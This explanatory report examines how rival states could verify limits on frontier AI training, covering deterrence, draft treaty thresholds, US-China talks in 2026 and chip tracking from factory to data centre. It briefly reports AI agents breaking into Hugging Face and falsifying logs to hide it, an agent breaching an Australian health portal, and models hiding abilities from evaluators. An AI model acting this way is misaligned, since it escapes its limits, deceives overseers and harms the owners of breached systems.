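# Verifying limits on national AI projects, and deterrence when an agreement is broken

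## What states would check, and why a violation could be dangerous

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that rival states agree to limit the most powerful systems they build. As with nuclear arms control, neither side would trust the other to keep the agreement without evidence. Verification means collecting and judging that evidence. It may establish a violation, which is an act that breaks an agreed limit, or reveal only an anomaly, which suggests a violation but could have an innocent cause. In either case, the other side must decide how to respond, and if it believes its rival is close to an overwhelming advantage, it may consider sabotage or even war.

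### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers build one using many thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for the large parallel calculations that AI requires. They install the chips in a data centre with fast links between them, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment. They then carry out a training run, the computation that produces the model or substantially improves it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start with random values. The chips compute the model's prediction of the next piece of a text, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

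The developer then trains the model further by giving it tasks, such as writing a program, scoring its attempts and adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or do tasks. It can use the same chips as training, and further training includes a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before the developer can score them. This overlap makes it harder for an inspector to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity.

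Some of this process leaves physical traces. Advanced chips come from a few factories and pass through shippers and customs. A large data centre needs land, power lines, substations and cooling equipment, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Other parts leave hardly any trace. A model's weights would fit on a handful of drives, and a researcher can remember a training method. A data centre also looks much the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

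Chips and buildings are therefore the natural things to check, but only while frontier training needs so many of them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) write that states can probably see a lot of one another's AI projects now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

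### Why accept limits, and why not on trust

Barnett and Scher worry most about loss of control. They expect that AI systems far better than people at every strategically relevant activity would, by default, pursue aims that conflict with human interests, disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. That forecast is pessimistic even among people who take the risk seriously, but a government can want limits without accepting it. In 2026, some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had already escaped their limits. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, but the Australian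 case shows that a country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a system built elsewhere.

Misuse also crosses borders. A model released by a company in one country could help a terrorist make a biological weapon that harms people in another.

States also fear a rival's lead in AI. A state would have a decisive strategic advantage if its lead were large enough to let it impose its will on all others, and some leaders talk as though AI might confer one. War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet for writing on defence and strategy, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. This fear makes a mutual limit attractive, but very hard to accept if states can't check that their rivals are complying.

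Suppose two rivals, State A and State B, have each promised not to train models above a certain size. If both keep the promise, both avoid some danger and neither falls behind. If State A keeps it while State B cheats, State B may gain a lead that State A can never make up. Neither state can see inside the other's data centres, so each has a reason to cheat in case the other already has, even if both would prefer that both comply. Checks can remove that reason if they reveal cheating within the breakout time, which is the time a cheater needs to reach the capability that the agreement exists to prevent.

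States may not accept checks. An article in War on the Rocks casts doubt on arms control for AI. Because the technology has so many civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect and states are reluctant to disclose what they have. They are also unsure how much military advantage they would be giving up. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new agreements.

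### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means discouraging an act by convincing the other side that it would lose by acting. A state can threaten to punish the act afterwards, or it can make sure the act would fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

A simple sum connects deterrence with verification. Let p be State B's own estimate of the chance that State A would catch it cheating in time and respond. Let G be what State B gains if it gets away with cheating, and L what it loses if it does not. State B does better to comply when

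pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently L/G > (1 − p)/p.

If State B puts its chance of being caught, p, at 0.9, a loss a little over one ninth of the gain is enough to deter it. At 0.5 the loss must exceed the gain, and at 0.1 it must be more than nine times the gain. So good inspection lets a state rely on milder threats. But if cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the gain, G, may be so large that no believable penalty is enough unless p is very close to 1. These thresholds also hold only if State B expects State A to carry out its threat, which State B may doubt if doing so would seriously harm State A.

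Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which a state has if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. Missile submarines and mobile launchers are valuable largely because an attacker would struggle to find them all. When both sides have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither can expect to gain by striking first. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

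Advanced AI might upset this. Suppose that State B's project produced a reliable way to track submarines and mobile launchers, or to disable the command system that would order retaliation. State A would still have its warheads, but it could no longer count on being able to use them after an attack. Nobody has shown that AI will make this possible, but a government might act on the fear anyway. If it is strong today and expects to be helpless in two years, it has a motive to attack before its rival becomes too strong, which is called preventive attack.

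This is why breaking an AI limit could be more dangerous than it would seem from the hardware involved. If inspectors discover an undeclared data centre, their government may conclude that a nuclear rival is about to escape from mutual assured destruction (MAD). It may be wrong, having based that conclusion on an anomaly.

### An agreement with checks, or a standoff with threats

States could restrain one another's AI projects in two ways. Under a verified agreement, they accept a stated limit and checks on whether they are keeping to it. In a standoff, they don't need an agreement, because each holds back for fear that its rivals will wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a standoff regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

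Barnett and Scher describe both, as two of four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. Their name for the standoff is Threat of Sabotage. The verified agreement appears as Off Switch and Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop dangerous AI development when it chose to, and the Halt is a global moratorium on frontier AI, lasting until developers have good grounds for thinking that they can resume safely. They rate how much of each major risk the four scenarios carry:

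| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop frontier AI, and eventually stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
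| Threat of Sabotage | States slow one another's projects by threatening to interfere | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgements of an institute that openly favours a halt. A reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely would see much less difference between the rows. The entry for war under Threat of Sabotage is harder to dismiss, because the regime works by threatening hostile acts against nuclear-armed states. Barnett and Scher list escalation and uncertain stability among its drawbacks.

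Barnett and Scher draw these scenarios as a branching tree, in which one can turn into another. They ask what might move the world from Threat of Sabotage to an agreement with verification. Candidates include credible promises of non-aggression and sharing the benefits of AI. This change seems possible because the standoff already requires states to observe one another's projects. The standoff also depends on security that is good enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet poor enough for rival states to follow progress and interfere with it. That range is narrow, and a government could leave it simply by guarding its laboratories better. An agreement could replace some of the spying with inspections that both sides accept.

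Moving from an agreement to deterrence may be easier than the reverse. Suppose State A catches State B building in secret and the agreement collapses. State A loses its inspections but keeps its satellites and spies, and it has a new reason to fear State B's lead. It then has most of what it needs to threaten sabotage. States negotiating limits would therefore be wise to consider what standoff they would face if the limits failed.

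### Where the United States and China stand

By early December 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but not to limit AI development. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* recounts that President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but that little further cooperation followed. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

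Xi's state visit to Washington later that month strengthened the arrangement. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same two items but calls the first a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both versions, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

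The governments did not settle how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

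A War on the Rocks article classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental war. It notes that the arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and are not arms control. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures can be useful, but a state can easily drop them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

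Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed somewhat larger hopes in a speech on 10 November. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods would still fall far short of letting a rival examine one's models. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad.

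Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding appears to be oral. According to VOA, neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

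The Shenzhen understanding has no verification or enforcement either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how it will work. The promise would be hard to check in any case, because states would need to know whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. That decision happens inside a command post and leaves nothing like the outward traces of a large data centre.

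Trump's position on binding rules is unclear. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times. Under the September texts, another session of the dialogue was due by November, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI regulation, trade and Taiwan are on the agenda there, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in the German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

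## Writing limits that another state can check

An inspector can't verify a political goal such as "humans should stay involved in military decisions" or "nobody should build an AI system that people can't control". Negotiators first have to turn the goal into a claim about something specific, such as a number of chips, the size of a computation or the result of a test. That claim only partly captures the goal, because the things that are easiest to check are rarely the things that make AI dangerous.

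### From a goal to a claim

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published a paper by twelve authors from both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It presents three complementary ways to check such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

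Suppose State A and State B agree to ban training runs above a certain size, to prevent anyone from building a system that people can't control. State B must then support two claims. The first is that the chips at its declared sites, which are the facilities it has reported and opened to checks, did not carry out a banned run between two given dates. Logs, electricity records and inspections can all help check this. The second is that State B has no chips elsewhere that could carry out such a run. This is much harder to support, because State B must show that there are no such chips anywhere else in the country.

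Oversight depends on people who can notice cheating, such as inspectors, auditors and employees. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among its mechanisms and warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Proof depends on mathematics. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the result, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. The infrastructure approach builds checks into the equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme with special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They think that states could verify rules on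 data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Proofs and monitoring hardware produce evidence about chips that the other side knows of, but not about hidden chips unless the manufacturer built the monitoring in. State A would therefore have to rely mostly on people and intelligence to check State B's second claim. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

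Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through three example goals. The first is to locate AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or future chips could report their rough location by timing signals to servers around the world. The second is to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Inspectors would exclude facilities too small to matter, then seek evidence that the rest did permitted work. The third is to verify that a model test is genuine, meaning that the developer supplied the right model, the test protects both sides' secrets and it measures what it is supposed to.

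Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to show the range of methods, and don't claim that an agreement should pursue exactly these. They suggest that an ideal agreement might allow dangerous development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They found the science of AI safety too undeveloped to build on, so they used the size of training runs as a stand-in. Most of the methods they describe would need years of research, but they think physical access to data centres could often replace missing technology. A state could therefore have an agreement sooner if it let foreign inspectors see more.

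### Counting chips and measuring training runs

A cap on the number of AI chips is the easiest limit to state. To check this cap, the other side has to know how many chips the factories have made and where they have gone. This is laborious, but chips are physical objects that stay countable for years. A chip count measures a state's capacity but gives little information about how the state is using it, because the same chips can be used for training and inference. A state could also replace its old chips with faster ones without increasing the count.

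A draft treaty from MIRI, the institute that favours a halt, avoids the second problem by measuring computing power instead of counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the NVIDIA H100 as its unit, a widely used AI chip rated at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two. To keep owners from escaping the rules by splitting a large cluster into small ones, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task.

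A cap on the size of a training run addresses the danger more directly, since the most capable models have tended to need the largest runs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. The total FLOP used in training is fairly easy to define and measure. They point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit like this lets the parties avoid arguing over what counts as "dangerous". To check a training cap, though, State A has to know what each large group of chips was computing and for how long.

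A limit on total FLOP also leaves room for cheating. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer could argue that 8-bit operations should count for less. The MIRI draft rules this out by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer could also split one run into a series of smaller ones, each starting from the weights that the last one produced, so the agreement needs a rule for adding them together. Or it could spread the run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, and that a ban would encourage this.

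A developer can get around a training cap without hiding anything. It can get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer when it is used, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Better training methods also let a permitted run achieve what once took a forbidden one, so a fixed cap grows weaker every year.

States that won't accept a cap might accept a duty to give notice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China could carry out training runs of any size if they declared the large ones in advance and allowed monitoring. This would reduce the chance of a surprise without slowing either country. State A could accept such a rule if it expected any lead in AI to be brief. If it expected to reach a decisive strategic advantage first, it would have little reason to sign, because giving notice would help its rival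 respond.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold ties the limit directly to the danger. For instance, the parties might agree that a developer must stop if its model can carry out AI research with hardly any human help. American proposals for "pacing" AI are moving in this direction. In July 2026, leading figures at the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company's work passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer uses. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more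 good than harm, and present their proposal as preparation.

Checking such a threshold requires far more access than counting chips does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and the right to examine models during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, describes the proposal in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express. A government might tolerate this from a domestic auditor, but it would be much more reluctant to give the same access to a rival's official, who would learn how to build the model while checking it.

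The tests may also give the wrong answer. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, the abilities of frontier models were still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' ability to test them. A state could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, or train the real one to do badly on the agreed test. The model might also hide its abilities without being told to. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is official guidance and not law, lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. The threshold also takes effect late, because a developer has to at least partly build a dangerous model before anyone can measure the danger.

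A narrower rule would let developers train what they like but require models to pass agreed tests before release. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University wants rigorous evaluation at this stage of a model's ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge and deceive people. Dong adds in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography could let a developer prove facts about such work to outsiders without revealing the model's weights or data. Inspectors would have to confirm that the released model is the one they tested. Testing before release is a sensible check against misuse by the public, who don't have access to the model until then.

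Limits that apply only when a model is released to the public are poorly suited to a contest between states. A state could train a very powerful model, never release it, and give it to its army and its own AI researchers. China's existing rules show how this gap could arise. Zhao explains that they apply only if a company provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, although regulators can then examine how the company trained the model. A developer can also lose control of a system before release, as OpenAI did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

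### The reach of a full halt

A halt would forbid all frontier training, which would remove much of the argument about where to draw the line. But State A would have to be confident that nobody was doing such training anywhere. The MIRI draft comes close to a halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at all thinking tasks), while people keep using today's models. The draft's main numerical limits are as follows, where 10^24 means a one followed by 24 zeros.

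| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The state reports it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Permitted only at a declared site, under monitoring |

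These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and because they want a margin for better training methods. They call their numbers best guesses. The separate limit on further training exists because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many of them are public, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could try to stop anyone from improving them much.

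The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. On favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unsupervised, but a banned run would be very slow.

The draft also bans some research, because a state barred from larger training runs could still improve its models through better methods. Approved runs may use only techniques on an agreed list. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, and proposes checking on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a training method leaves little trace.

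A state could undermine such a halt without openly breaking it. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and a government could pass off general research as one of these. It could also obey every rule while keeping its chips and best engineers ready for the day it decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips shorten the breakout time. They write that if states dismantled the chips and the factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the use of today's AI.

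### Launchers and warheads

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice between limiting what they could count and limiting what they feared. In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles, meaning underground silos and the tubes on submarines. Each side could count these with its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

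The United States was already deploying the Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads that could strike separate targets. Replacing a single-warhead missile with one of these did not change the number of launchers. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, and the two arsenals grew by thousands of warheads under the freeze. Negotiators had foreseen this problem, and in 1970 each side proposed a ban on multiple warheads. The Soviet Union would not accept the American version because it required on-site inspection, and the United States would not accept the Soviet version because it did not ban flight tests.

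SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, partly fixed the problem with a counting rule. Once a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding one. Each side could observe the other's tests by radar, so neither had to look inside the other's silos.

AI chips resemble the launchers, and better training methods resemble the extra warheads because they let a state get more from the same number of chips. A counting rule for AI could likewise be based on the worst case, treating any cluster big enough for a banned run as suspect until its owner accounted for enough of the chips' time to rule out such a run. This would burden honest operators, but inspectors would not have to guess what an unexplained computation was for.

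Negotiators can also leave out what they can't check. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled in 1963 partly because Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement might omit AI in weapons for the same reason. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on mobile military devices to meet severe political resistance.

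### The case of State A and State B

An invented example with illustrative figures shows how these choices work out in numbers. State A and State B have agreed to declare all their AI chips and to carry out no training run above 10^26 FLOP. State B declares 1,000,000 chips but secretly uses another 20,000 undeclared chips for a run that will exceed the cap. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, which allows for time spent waiting for data.

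The hidden chips together deliver

20,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

To reach the cap they need

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12,500,000 seconds, or about 145 days.

A large state could afford the hidden chips, which would cost a little over $600 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. The 1,000,000 declared chips could together reach the cap in just under three days, so 2 per cent of their time over the 145 days would be enough for the banned run. State A therefore can't ignore small gaps in the records of declared sites.

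The wording of the agreement affects when State B breaks it. If the training cap were the only rule, State B would not violate the agreement until the run passed 10^26 FLOP, around day 145. If State A discovered the run on day 100, State B could say that it had always meant to stop before reaching the cap. Because the agreement also requires State B to declare its chips, State B is already in violation when the run begins. The MIRI draft goes further and requires a report before any run above 10^22 FLOP.

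A lower cap would not necessarily make State A safer. State B's 20,000 hidden chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. If State B took the full 145 days, it could reach the limit with 200 chips, and State A would have to find a cluster a hundredth of the size.

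## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data centre

State B's 20,000 hidden chips were all made in a factory that had to keep some record of them. An agreement could build on such records to track every AI chip from manufacture to destruction. State A would then look for gaps in the records as well as for hidden buildings.

Scher and Thiergart would prioritise tracking chips over searching for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so they think a state that already had the chips could hide them fairly easily. Inspecting every data centre would also waste effort, because most data centre power goes to work other than AI, and some data centres run secret government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart would still have states search for undeclared data centres, but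 they expect this to work reliably only for very large ones, with perhaps 50,000 chips or more.

### From the factory to the register

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on each silicon wafer, tests them and discards the faulty ones. A cheat could hide good chips among the discards. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 processors on each. If it reports that 70 per cent of them worked, it has to account for 420,000. If 75 per cent really worked, there are another 30,000 working chips that appear in no record, which is more than State B needs. Inspectors would have to count the wafers, see the test results and watch the factory destroy the rejects.

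A packaging plant then joins each working processor to stacks of very fast memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, so their sales provide a second way to count AI chips. If each finished chip takes six stacks, the 30,000 extra processors need 180,000 stacks that somebody must have sold. A shortage of this memory probably limited the number of AI chips that China could finish in 2026. This check is weaker against a state that makes its own processors and memory, because it could falsify the records for both. Scher and Thiergart would also track the machines that print the finest circuits. They think this tracking could prevent secret production for years.

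Each finished chip would be entered in a register with its identity, owner and location, and its owner would report every sale or move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a register to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. A serial number on a sticker identifies a chip poorly because anyone can move the sticker. Some chips, including the H100, also hold a private key, a secret number that lets a chip sign messages in a way that no other device can copy. An inspector could identify such a chip by having it sign a message. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect the key against a determined state, and whoever extracted it could make another device pass as the original chip.

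### Sales, inspections and scrap

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. One way to track the chips is to trace a random sample through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this as the weakest of its methods for locating chips, because sellers can forge documents and hide who owns a company.

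Even honest records may not agree. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, says the roughly 50,000 missing chips may have been smuggled, but that possibly none were. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the company "counted every one".

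A visit should settle such a question unless it is staged. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations that the men loosened genuine labels with a hair dryer, filled a site with dummy servers carrying those labels, and had one of their number pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by switching the machines on. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an owner to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice, which an owner who had only a dummy server could not do.

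It also matters who inspects. Nvidia and Super Micro have often left the checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in the next sale, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Comparing a buyer's servers with its data-centre capacity might have raised suspicion earlier. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials told Bloomberg that the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. Nvidia responds that a start-up's plan to grow is not a warning sign.

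The last entry in the register for each chip records its destruction. If an owner could write off a chip by filling in a form, falsely reporting it as scrapped would become the easiest way to hide it. Inspectors would need to confirm the chip's identity, watch it being crushed and record the result.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A server in a known place can check a chip's location from a distance. It sends the chip an unpredictable question, the chip signs an answer with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d is therefore at most

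d = 300t ÷ 2 = 150t kilometres.

If a chip answers a server's signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. It is probably much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the equipment along the way adds delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine estimates from several servers to identify the region where the chip is located. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

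A cheater can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. A quick reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur is therefore good evidence that the chip is not in Beijing, unless someone has extracted the chip's key and is using it to reply from another device in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. A chip in a warehouse doesn't reply, so the rules would have to set how long a chip can stay silent before inspectors visit.

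Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce these checks within about a year, but Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years. The estimates differ mainly because Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart assume an opposing state willing to spend billions on cheating. The longer estimate is the better guide for an agreement between rivals.

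Checking a chip's location is also easier for export controls, which only require knowing what country the chip is in. To verify an agreement, State A would need to know whether a chip was at State B's declared site or in a hidden building 30 kilometres away. That distance adds only about 0.3 milliseconds to a signal's round trip through fibre, so State A would need a trusted server at or very near the declared site. Even then, State A would not learn what the chip was computing or who was using it over the internet.

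### The American bill and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but at that point had not yet passed the latest one.

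The act may not lead to signal-based tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the post's main objection is sound. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can put things in order first.

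The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. The staff never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

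Nvidia offers data centre owners free software, called Fleet Intelligence, to monitor their chips. It estimates a chip's location from the time the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited by TechInformed. Nvidia first presented the software as optional, but on 30 November it said that it would require it at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

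The software suits owners who want to cooperate, because they install it themselves. Its strongest feature is a cryptographic test that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but Nvidia says this test works only on its two newest generations of chips, which excludes the H100.

In 2025 China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its chips contained backdoors, which would let outsiders secretly reach or disable them. Tom's Hardware connects the summons with verification functions like these. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and it has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence software so that others can examine it. A government still has reason to be wary of foreign equipment that reports on its data centres to a rival. Under an agreement, both states would have to examine the chip designs and test finished chips, or build the tracking device together.

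### Chips already off the books

Nobody knows how many chips have left legal channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

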